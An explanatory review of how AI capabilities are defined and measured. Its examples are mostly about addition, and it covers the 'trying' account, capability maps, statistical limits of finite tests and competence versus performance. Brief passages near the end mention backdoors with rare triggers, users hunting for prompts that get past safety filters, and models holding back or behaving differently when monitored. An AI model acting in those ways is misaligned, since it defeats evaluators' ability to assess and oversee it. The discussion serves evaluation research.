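Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional definition to AI. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They begin with three requirements for any account of capabilities.

- **Reliability.** Success has to be more than a stroke of luck. They imagine UNIFORM, a program that picks each piece of text at random. It could produce the right answer to any question, but hardly anyone would say that it can answer questions.
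- **Competence as distinct from performance.** A vase expert does not lose the ability to spot forgeries when the lights go out. In the same way, a model can have a capability and fail to show it because of a poor prompt.
- **Success that is not coincidental.** An expert who has memorised the label of every vase in the room gets them all right without detecting a single forgery.

Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers use a simpler definition, under which a model can add if there are *some* conditions in which it reliably gives correct sums. This accounts for luck and bad prompts but not for coincidence, because it would also credit a model that repeats answers supplied in the prompt. Their own definition adds a condition. A model can add if there are some background conditions in which, across many pairs of numbers, it reliably gives the correct sum *whenever its output is best explained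 as directed at adding*. They call being directed at a task "trying", but do not claim that the model has a will or an intention.

To find out whether a model is "trying" to add, a tester changes the input in two ways. Changing a number should change the answer. Changing only the wording should leave the answer alone. Harding and Sharadin apply this to three prompts, each of which produces the answer 57:

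| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | "Trying" to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | Answer becomes 58 | Answer stays 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever I ask. What is 23 + 34? | Answer stays 57 | Answer stays 57 | No |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 whatever I ask. What is 23 + 34? | Answer probably changes | Answer probably changes | No |

The tester then discards the outputs on which the model was not "trying" and measures its success on the rest. Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 sums and gets 686 of the other 700 right. Its score on an ordinary benchmark would be 68.6%, but it succeeded on 98% of the sums it attempted. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the evidence is weaker when the model attempts a smaller share of the tasks.

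The distinction also helps explain why different prompts improve performance. Harding and Sharadin suggest that showing a model a few solved examples works partly by getting it to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

Harding and Sharadin's test for "trying" can overstate a model's ability when a tester applies it strictly to each answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a long sum right each time and never makes the same mistake twice. Its answers to the "+" and "plus" versions will agree only when both are right, which happens 36% of the time. The tester would discard the answers that disagree as non-attempts, and the model would appear to add perfectly. But Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to apply their definition. The definition itself can avoid this result, because an answer that is wrong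 in a single digit is still best explained as a failed attempt to add.

The paper itself describes other limits. No behavioural test can separate two capabilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. In translation, almost any change to the wording also changes the task. It is also unclear how much a tester must reword a question to be sure the model has not memorised it. In such cases, the paper suggests looking at the model's internal workings.

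A more awkward case is a model trained so effectively that no prompt can get it to attempt some harmful task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest the account could also require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, which depends on how likely the model is to produce it. If an outside content filter blocks every harmful output instead, the model keeps its general ability, but the system that includes the filter lacks it. Here they follow the philosophers who say that packing masks a glass's fragility.

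### Why no benchmark can define a capability

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition, which deliberately leaves out benchmarks because a benchmark's questions are fixed, while the right questions depend on where people will use the model. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, a benchmark of film reviews in general is a poor guide. Harding and Sharadin call the difference between the capability a benchmark measures and the one that matters in use an operationalisation gap, and they think every benchmark has one.

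Most capabilities have no benchmark. Nobody has written one for organising a particular person's calendar, but a model may still be able to do it. Some capabilities may never have a good benchmark, such as writing beautiful poetry, where people disagree about what counts as success, or making scientific discoveries, where nobody can write the answer key beforehand.

A benchmark also doesn't determine how to set up the test for each model. Using the same prompt for every model may hamper one more than another, even though it looks fair, just as dim light might hamper one vase expert more than another. Harding and Sharadin would give each model the conditions in which it does best, as long as it is still "trying" to do the task. A benchmark score is therefore evidence of a capability, and often the best available, but having the capability is not the same as getting that score.

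### A map in place of an average

Harding and Sharadin's definition gives a yes-or-no answer. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, want to measure how a model's chance of success changes with the conditions. They compare an ordinary benchmark score to measuring the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips objects into the cup, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, then checks whether the liquid passed its mark, the chocolate melted or the person flinched. If five out of eight results are positive, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". Hotter tea tends to get a higher figure, but the figure depends on which objects were available, and it gives no basis for measuring anything hotter or colder than those objects can detect.

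A score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same defects. Suppose two models take a test with an equal number of addition problems at each length from one to eight digits. Model A gets every problem of up to five digits right and every longer one wrong. Model B gets five in eight right at every length. Both score 62.5%, but a shop that only adds five-digit amounts can rely on A and not on B. If the tester includes the same number of problems at nine and ten digits, A's score falls to 50% and B's stays the same, although neither model has changed.

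The average is not useless. It correctly predicts how each model will do on another test with the same mix of lengths, and on Kane's approach a developer could make exactly that claim. It just doesn't describe what either model is disposed to do with a sum of a given length. For that, Voudouris and colleagues propose to estimate:

p(v | π, θ)

The probability of a behaviour v depends on the conditions π and the properties θ of the system. For example, Bie and colleagues proposed the formula (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> for addition. Here v is a correct sum, π is the number n of close carries, and θ is the model's chance p of an error at each one.

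Voudouris and colleagues describe four steps, which for addition might go as follows:

| Step | For addition |
|---|---|
| Define the system | Decide whether to test the model alone or with a code tool |
| Propose which conditions affect success | Longer numbers and more carries make an error more likely |
| Find a way to measure those conditions before testing | Count the digits and the carries in each problem |
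| Vary the conditions and record how often the system succeeds | Give it many sums for each combination of length and carries |

The first step matters because a glass in a protective box is still fragile, while the glass and box together are not. The third step keeps the measurement from being circular. If "hard" only means "the models got it wrong", then saying that a model failed because the sum was hard explains nothing. This circularity is also their main complaint about the statistical models that infer difficulty from models' scores.

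Testers can carry out these steps without knowing how the model adds. Voudouris and colleagues require that the conditions cause the change in success, but they don't require an account of the mechanism inside the model. Similarly, one can find the force that breaks a glass without studying its molecules. They also separate capabilities from propensities, which vary with incentives rather than with difficulty. A model that refuses to help with a pupil's homework may lack the propensity to add for pupils, even if it adds well.

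Their own example is multi-step arithmetic. They would vary the number of steps, the number of digits and the complexity of the carrying, and look for thresholds, gradual declines, or conditions that hurt performance only in combination. The result might be a full surface showing how performance varies with these conditions, or a summary such as the largest number of steps at which the model still nearly always succeeds. They describe this design but report no measurements.

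*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) comes close to carrying it out. The study measured addition in three checkpoints saved at different stages of a model's later training. Accuracy was between 97.7% and 99.6% on two-digit sums and fell at four and six digits. The study also varied the longest carry chain, which is the largest number of consecutive columns through which a carry passes. Among sums of the same length, accuracy did not fall steadily as the chains grew, though one would expect longer chains to be harder.

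A map of this kind changes what counts as a failure of the measurement. Under the strict view, a model that gets 75-digit sums wrong is a counterexample to any score taken to show that it can add. With a map, those errors count against the measurement only if the map shows high accuracy at 75 digits. The score no longer has to hold in every case, but the map has to be right about where the model fails, which is still demanding. If GPT-5 does better when the number of digits is a multiple of three, a smooth curve that falls with length is wrong at many points, even if its average is correct.

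### Who chooses the conditions

The tester chooses the relevant features of a task, guided by a theory of what makes it hard, and Voudouris and colleagues admit that such theories barely exist for AI. For addition, length and carries are natural choices because they make sums hard for people, but other features can affect a model's performance, such as how its tokenizer groups digits.

Notation turns out to matter as well. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares ordinary numbers with numbers that have a vertical bar between neighbouring digits, which the prompt explains:

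| Checkpoint | Ordinary numbers | Bars between digits |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| After preference training (training on comparisons of answers) | 78.7% | 67.5% |
| Fully trained | 85.9% | 56.3% |

The fully trained checkpoint is the best of the three at adding ordinary numbers but the worst when there are bars between the digits. A tester who varied only length and carries would have missed this, however many sums the test contained. The result matters little if the claim is that the model can add up invoices, since few invoices put bars between digits, but it matters if the claim is that the model has learned a general procedure for addition.

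Some conditions also change together unless the tester separates them. A three-digit sum is longer than a two-digit one, looks different and may involve an extra carry. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) separates these differences for small models trained on two-digit sums. In one set of problems, the numbers stay below 100 but are written in a three-digit layout. Two other sets use three-digit numbers, one with a carry into the hundreds column (289 + 173) and one without (241 + 320). If a model fails only on the sums with the carry, the layout is not the cause.

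Voudouris and colleagues expect the first guesses to be wrong. Early makers of thermometers also had a mistaken theory of heat, but they stated their assumptions and could correct them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes work from 2025 that began to measure broader abilities. That work used written rubrics to rate how much each question demands of several general abilities, then plotted success against those ratings. Such ratings can also predict results on new tasks, once someone has rated them.

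But the theory never shows that the map includes every relevant condition, and each new condition multiplies the number of tests needed. With ten levels of each condition and 100 sums for each combination, two conditions need 10,000 sums, four need a million and six need 100 million. Testers must therefore leave out most conditions, and the map doesn't show what happens when those conditions change.

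### Beyond the range tested

Voudouris and colleagues say that a good map can show what a system would do in untested conditions, including tasks too dangerous to try. They compare this to how engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it until it breaks. A tester might measure how a model performs on harmless tasks that resemble a dangerous one, then extrapolate from those results to the dangerous task.

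Addition shows how uncertain this can be even when the formula is correct. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) plots four models' accuracy against the length of the numbers, using up to 100 sums at each length. Suppose a model gets 96 of 100 twenty-digit sums right, and each sum has four close carries. A standard 95% margin of error puts its true accuracy between about 90% and 98%. A typical 100-digit sum has twenty close carries, five times as many. Bie and colleagues' formula therefore raises the twenty-digit accuracy to the fifth power, which gives a range of about 60% to 92%.

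The formula may also stop holding. Bie and colleagues tested it on sums with exactly fifteen close carries, counting how many of those carries a model got right before its first mistake. The results often matched the formula, but several models were slightly less likely to err at the last close carry than it predicts. The discrepancy is much larger for the models that collapsed on sums longer than those in their training, because a curve fitted to the shorter sums would not have predicted the collapse.

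Engineers face the same danger. A steel bar stretches in proportion to the load until it reaches its yield point, and then it stretches much more. Measurements below that point fall on a straight line and do not show where the line ends. Engineers can still make safe predictions because they have a theory of why steel yields and have tested many other bars until they broke. Voudouris and colleagues are right that a tester can draw the curve without knowing the mechanism. But to extend it, a tester needs some reason to think that the same causes will still apply, and knowing the mechanism is one of the best reasons.

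A tester can easily check a prediction about long sums by publishing the model's accuracy curve for sums of up to 20 digits, predicting its accuracy at 100 digits, and then giving it the longer sums. Nobody can safely run the corresponding check on a biological weapon. Voudouris and colleagues say the main scientific challenge is to find conditions that harmless and dangerous tasks share. Until someone finds them, a model's results on harmless tasks give little reason to believe any particular estimate of its accuracy on dangerous ones.

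## Whether finite tests can support a claim about every case

A prediction about 100-digit sums goes beyond the range of problems a tester has tried, but most problems inside that range are usually untested too. An addition test of 1,000 problems covers only a tiny part of the family, and any claim about the rest is an inference. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out which of these inferences a finite test can support. A test can support a claim about any model's average performance, but it generally can't support the claim that a model is right in every case unless the tester knows something about the model besides its answers.

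Wu and colleagues define a capability relative to a task family. For addition, each pair of numbers can be a task of its own, with a mark of 1 for a wrong sum and 0 for a right one. A capability is then any quantity that depends only on how the model responds across the whole family. It could be:

- the average error, which is the share of wrong sums when problems arrive in some stated mix
- the worst-case risk, which is the model's highest chance of error on any problem
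- the error count, which is the number of problems in the family that the model gets wrong.

None of these mentions a benchmark, so the definition avoids the operationist's mistake of letting the test define the trait. It also ignores mechanism, so Block's look-up machine and a calculator have the same capability if they give the same answers. On this account, a test measures a capability if, for every model under consideration, its estimate falls within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This includes models whose errors are where the test is least likely to find them.

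### Why averages are easy

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 problems at random from the roughly 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of numbers of up to ten digits, and a model gets 980 right. With 95% confidence, its accuracy on the whole family is between about 97% and 99%. This holds however the model works and wherever its errors are, because the tester chose the problems at random. By a standard inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) problems are always enough to estimate accuracy to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For a margin of three percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 2,050 problems, whether the family has 8,100 members or 10<sup>20</sup>.

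A finite test can estimate a model's average mark because every mark is between 0 and 1. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* that testers can estimate the average of any bounded score from a finite sample, but not the average of every unbounded one. Cross-entropy, a common measure of how well a language model predicts text, is unbounded. It averages −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gives to a document x. If a model gives zero probability to a document that turns up once in a million, its cross-entropy is infinite, yet a test on 10,000 documents has a 99% chance of missing that document. If each document were instead scored 0 or 1, failing on that one would change the average by only one millionth. Rare failures hardly affect the average of a bounded score, so the average is easy to estimate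 but reveals very little about them.

### Many settings at once

An average also depends on the mix of problems. Suppose a developer sells an addition model to m shops, each with its own mix of sums, and wants to know the model's accuracy at every shop to within ε. Wu and colleagues show that if the shops have nothing in common, the developer needs on the order of m/ε² tests.

In the proof, each shop poses only one problem. A separate coin toss for each shop sets the model's chance of getting that problem wrong slightly above or slightly below one half (½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε), so results from one shop give no information about another. Telling the two chances apart takes on the order of 1/ε² tests per shop. If there are m shops and far fewer than m/ε² tests in all, at least one shop gets too few. Measuring only how badly the model does at its worst shop takes no fewer tests, because any shop might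 be the worst.

Real shops' sums overlap, so one test can give information about several of them. The tester can draw every problem from a single mix q and reuse the results. To estimate the error rate at shop i, the tester multiplies each mark by p<sub>i</sub>(z)/q(z), where p<sub>i</sub>(z) is how often problem z comes up at that shop and q(z) is how often it comes up in the test. Problems that are common at the shop but rare in the test then count for more. The estimate is right on average, but large weights make it noisy, because a few results dominate it. Wu and colleagues measure the noise with the χ²-divergence:

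χ²(p‖q) = Σ<sub>z</sub> q(z) · (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²

For any q, some shop has the largest divergence. The χ²-radius V is the smallest that the tester can make this largest divergence by choosing q well. The number of tests needed is then at most on the order of:

(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²

V is 0 if every shop has the same mix and m − 1 if the shops have nothing in common, in which case overlap saves no tests. Suppose there are twenty kinds of sum, and each shop's sums are spread evenly over ten of them. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, so there could be that many different shops. A tester who draws evenly from all twenty kinds gives a result a weight of 2 if its kind comes up at the shop and 0 if it doesn't, so V is at most 1. For a margin of five points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 12,000 tests, compared with about 74 million for testing each shop separately. Both figures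 leave out constant factors, but these are far too small to account for the difference.

The log(m/δ) is there because all m estimates have to be right at once, and Wu and colleagues show that some such growth with m is unavoidable. Their proof that the dependence on V is unavoidable covers only tests that don't badly undersample problems common at some shop. The method assumes that the tester knows each shop's mix, and gives no protection if a shop's mix changes after the test.

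### Errors in places nobody tests

A claim that a model is correct in every case is much harder to support than a claim about its average accuracy. For example, there are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, problems that add two 20-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575). Suppose one model gets them all right, and another fails only when the first number is 613,204 and the second is from 88,000 to 90,000. The second model gives 2,001 wrong answers, so its accuracy is about 99.9999998%. A tester who reports near-perfect average accuracy is right about both models. But only the first is correct in every case, and a tester can't tell them apart without posing one of those 2,001 problems.

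Wu and colleagues' Theorem 3.10 turns this into a limit on testing. Suppose each problem is a string of n bits, and a tester who may ask T questions wants to know the error count to within M. If

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2<sup>n−2</sup>

then no method of testing succeeds with probability at least two thirds for every model. For the 20-bit sums, n is 40. If M is 1,000, then 2M + 1 is 2,001, and the limit applies to any tester who asks up to about 137 million questions.

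In the proof, a coin toss decides whether the model is perfect or is wrong on a block of 2,001 consecutive problems at a random position. The problems are ordered by the 40-bit number formed by writing one 20-bit number after the other. As long as the answers are right, they give no hint about where the block might be, so choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help. Each question has about 2,001 chances in 2<sup>40</sup> of falling in the block, so 137 million questions together have at most one chance in four of hitting it.

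So the tester will usually see only correct answers and must then estimate the number of errors. Any estimate will be wrong for one of the two models, because a number up to 1,000 is too low for the flawed model, which makes 2,001 errors, and a number above 1,000 is too high for the perfect one. Overall, the tester fails at least three times in eight, which is more than the theorem's one in three.

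The theorem would be trivial if it allowed models of unlimited complexity, since some model could be wrong on any given case. Wu and colleagues therefore restrict it to functions that a small circuit can compute. This restriction doesn't help the tester, because the flawed model needs only a working adder and two comparisons to check whether a problem falls in the block. The theorem holds even if the tester asks more questions than there are bits in a full description of the model, because nearly all the flawed models would give the same correct answers, so each answer rules out very few of them.

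A tester who knew that any errors came in a block of at least 2,001 consecutive problems would be sure to find them by posing every 2,001st problem, about 549 million in all. If there might be a single wrong answer anywhere, the tester would have to pose all 1.1 trillion. Spreading the problems out evenly also gets harder as tasks vary in more ways. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the number of samples needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A tester can still estimate an average without covering the family.

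### What a clean record does support

If a model gets n random problems right and none wrong, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. This is because a model with error rate p gets all n right with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For the 20-bit sums, this gives:

| Random problems, all answered correctly | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong answers it still allows |
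|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 11 billion |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1 billion |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1.1 million |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1,100 |

Answering all 3,000 problems correctly is good evidence that the model rarely makes mistakes, but it could still get about a billion problems wrong. The result is almost no evidence against the block of 2,001 errors, because a random sample of 3,000 problems would include at least one of them only about once in 183,000 samples.

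Many published tests are too small even for modest claims about rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful replies. A model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, and a 59% chance on AdvBench. To cut that chance below 5%, a tester needs at least 2,995 prompts, and the largest set has 2,100. For a rate of one in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have that many. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, also find that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities used too few trials for the policy claims based on them. They describe a way to test in stages that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, but it still can't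 support a claim about every case.

When the family of problems is small, a tester can pose every one, as with the 8,100 two-digit sums. But if the model chooses its words partly at random, even a perfect score doesn't show that it will always answer correctly. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none, because there are too many inputs to try. In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) prove a stronger version, which holds even if the tester could run infinitely many tests. If a system can respond differently to the same input, its past responses can't rule out a different one next time. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting 47 + 85 wrong and never errs on any other two-digit sum. A tester who poses each sum once will see no errors 99.9% of the time. Trying every input gives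 certainty only if the tester already knows that the system is deterministic, and tests alone can't establish that.

### Knowing more than the answers

The impossibility result applies to testers who see only a model's answers and know little about what kind of model it is. Wu and colleagues use parity functions to show that a tester who knows more can be certain. A parity function reports whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Two parity functions that look at different sets of positions disagree on exactly half of all strings. So if a tester knows that a model computes some parity function, each random problem has an even chance of exposing a wrong one, and a wrong one passes 20 random problems about once in a million. With 40-bit strings, the tester can be certain after 40 chosen problems, each with a single 1 in a different position, because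 each answer shows whether the function looks at that position.

Addition would be just as easy to test if the tester knew enough about the model. If the model always answers a + b with ra + sb, for some fixed numbers r and s, the tester can find both numbers from the problems 1 + 0 and 0 + 1, and the model can add if both are 1. Keystone sets rely on a similar assumption, that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. The tests can't justify such an assumption, because a model that computes ra + sb everywhere except in a small untested block would give the same answers. Justifying it requires knowing how the model works or how its makers built it.

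A formal verifier reasons from a program's code to a conclusion about a whole range of inputs, instead of running the program on one input at a time. Torabi Dashti and Basin note that analysis of source code can show that a program never behaves in a certain way, which black-box tests can't. For complicated programs, the proof may cover only some of the inputs, so *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof with sampling from the rest. Its example is a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.6% of the inputs in use. One proof covers all the smaller inputs, and the tester samples only the larger ones.

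Proving part of a program correct can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion runs, a tester who relies on sampling alone needs about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur, three million runs on the remaining inputs are enough. If it covers all but a millionth, 3,000 are enough. If the proof covers every input, no sampling is needed and the claim holds in every case.

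Complete proofs are hard to get even for conventional software. Ray and Thakkar began with 601 programs from a standard collection for testing verification tools. They set aside 475, including 158 that used features their tool doesn't support and 147 that took too long to run. Their method found an exact failure rate for 59 of the remaining 126. A large language model has billions of parameters, and its behavior is hard to predict from its code, so a proof that it adds correctly in every case is much further off. It is much easier to prove that a short addition program is correct and give the model access to it, but that proof doesn't cover the model's use of the program. Bie and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Pro that a model with a code tool can still fail to use it or miscopy the result.

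A tester can also check each answer as it comes. This is most useful when answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it is hard to split a very large number into its prime factors, but anyone with a computer can multiply the proposed factors together and see whether they give the original number. If a system releases only answers that pass a sound check, it never releases a wrong one, even if the model often produces them. Passing the check shows that those answers are correct, but it doesn't show that the model is reliable, since the model may fail on the next problem and leave the user with no answer.

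In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a language for engineering designs, and revised their work until a checker found no errors. All 604 cases eventually passed, so each of those designs is known to follow the rules being checked. For new cases of the same kind, the paper claims only that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence, and it makes no claim about arbitrary inputs. A design can also follow every rule of the language without matching what the user described, so an output check gives certainty only about the property it checks.

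### How far this applies to trained models

Theorem 3.10 is about the worst case, in which a model's errors sit in a small block at a random position. Developers don't normally put errors in such a block, and training seems to produce errors of a different kind. Many of the addition mistakes that Bie and colleagues found came at close carries, which turn up in most long sums, so a tester who draws long sums at random will soon run into them.

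In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied where rare errors fall. They took word problems from GSM8K, turned the names and numbers into blanks, and filled these in to make about 100,000 versions of each problem. They ran three small models on every version and took a majority vote over several answers, which removes most random slips. The remaining errors were heavily clustered. In one problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The model would correctly work out that it needed 2/7 of 84, then give 12 instead of 24. On another problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors occurred when one of the numbers was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

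When errors cluster, a tester who has found a few can measure how common they are with fewer runs. Kim and colleagues first test random versions of a problem, note which values appear in the failures, and then draw those values more often. They correct for the uneven sampling with the same kind of weights that Wu and colleagues use for overlapping settings. In the best case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the problem with 35 × 43, this gave an equally precise estimate of the failure rate with 156 times fewer runs. For every other pairing of model and problem, the reduction was less than 20-fold, and there was almost none where errors were common and spread out.

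These results show that a tester can often do much better than the worst case, but they don't rule out small hidden blocks of errors in trained models. Kim and colleagues reported savings only for models and problems with enough failures to study, so their evidence leaves out the rarest kinds of failure. Their search also has nothing to guide it until it finds a first failure. On one of their problems, gpt-oss-20b failed about once in 3,900 versions, which is rare for a benchmark but easy to find with a computer, whereas the block of 2,001 errors takes up one problem in 549 million. When a model got all of a million sampled versions right, Kim and colleagues reported an upper bound of about five failures per million, the same bound they would report for any other system with that record.

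The clusters they did find also give testers reason not to trust their intuition about where errors will be. Few people would expect a model that can take 3/7 of a number to have trouble with 2/7. Burden raises a similar puzzle about a chess computer that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. Testers who concentrate on problems that people find hard could miss such failures, but a random sample will include them if they are common enough.

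Sometimes people do place errors deliberately. Someone who tampers with a model's training can give it a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. The trigger may be as rare as the block in the proof, and whoever plants it can choose one that no benchmark is likely to contain. Wu and colleagues see a parallel between their result and work on the limits of detecting backdoors. Users can also make rare errors matter more by looking for them. An error rate of one in a million is harmless to a shop processing ordinary invoices, but not to a developer whose users search for the one prompt in a million that gets past a safety filter.

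It is reasonable to think that an ordinary model is unlikely to have a hidden block of errors, but testing adds little support for that judgment. If a tester initially sees a 1% chance that a model has the block of 2,001 errors and is otherwise perfect, the chance is still about 0.75% after 137 million correct answers. The tester's confidence comes almost entirely from beliefs about how training produces errors, and a developer who claims that a model is right in every case has to defend those beliefs as well as report the score.

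## What a single success or failure shows

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a single test doesn't establish whether a model can add. Testers who cannot check every case often argue from a few, and sometimes from one. Some conclude that a model can't add because it got 47 + 85 wrong, or that it can because it got a hard sum right.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Fluent English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" even though they know the past tense of "swim". Most also fail to follow "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which obeys the rules of English but strains their working memory. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin has a different problem,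 because they don't know the language at all.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses studies of infants and chimpanzees to apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a vocal tract, it is more reasonable to conclude from his failure that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

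Firestone wants researchers to allow for such obstacles when they compare machines with people. For example, image-recognition programs that could only choose from a fixed list of labels labelled some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These answers looked like bizarre mistakes, but people who had to choose from the same kind of list picked the program's answer more often than chance.

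*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that language models lack the human gap between competence and performance, because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how they handle sentences like the one about the mouse. But other conditions do matter for such sentences. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people matched verbs to subjects across nested clauses better than models did. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

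### Failures that disappear under better conditions

More time does help models with many other tasks. A token is a short piece of text, and a token budget limits how much a model can read and write while it works. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. The table shows how much the models' average score rose on the same tasks.

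| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

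On the first two benchmarks, models failed some problems under the usual budget because they ran out of tokens before finishing. The gains from a larger budget varied widely between models, and the gain on FrontierMath was only one or two more problems solved, out of a sample of 12. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, a larger budget hardly helped, so a shortage of tokens is a poor explanation for the failures there.

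A tight limit can even stop a model from answering at all. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a model that could write at most 1,536 tokens used up its whole allowance on reasoning and returned nothing for 36% to 50% of questions, depending on the prompt. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, and one retry at 8,192, it left only 1.8% to 5.4% of the same questions blank. An ordinary grader would have marked all those blanks as wrong answers. (The larger limit produced answers, which is not to say that they were all right.)

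A failure rate also doesn't show why an agent failed. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) classifies 3,725 failed attempts at tasks that require tools. Half went over a limit on tokens or tool calls, and another 29% hit the limit on the length of a single reply. The agent reached a wrong conclusion in only 5.5%. The difference matters to anyone judging what the agent can do, though it may not matter to someone with a fixed budget.

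The form of answer a test requires can also cause failures. Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways of testing whether a model knows that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". A tester can ask the model which sentence is better, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. Comparing probabilities gives different and often better results, because it doesn't also require the model to answer questions about grammar.

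No single allowance for reasoning suits every task. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested two models on three visual tasks with four allowances for reasoning. Any amount of reasoning helped on one task, but on another the models did best on average with none.

### Older models and general conclusions

Published failures often come from models that were already out of date when researchers tested them. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to screen 112,303 papers, nearly all from 2022 to early 2026, and found 18,574 that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. For 12,668 of these papers, they compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time. They measured the difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one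 scale and puts GPT-5 at 150.

The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, was still the most common choice in early 2026.

Few papers described the test conditions fully. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of 4,766 papers. Of those on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on, and 5.6% of those on models that can use tools stated whether the model had any. Yet they estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

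The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 18.4% of the full texts gave a testing date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points, and among 746 papers with a stated date it was 3.52. The median gap stayed above zero under every assumption they tried.

They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind than papers with positive ones, and found no evidence that they did. They didn't repeat the tests on better models, so it is unknown how many of the reported failures would disappear. But the lag matters more for failures than for successes. If an old model can diagnose a disease from a case report, newer ones probably can too, whereas an old model's failure shows little about newer ones.

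### When a failure counts

A model may also hold back on a test, and *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews studies of whether models behave differently when monitored. With so many possible excuses, a determined defender can explain away any failure, and if every excuse is accepted, no test can show that a capability is absent. For example, a model that fails with a million tokens might have needed ten million, a better prompt, or a tool that nobody has written yet.

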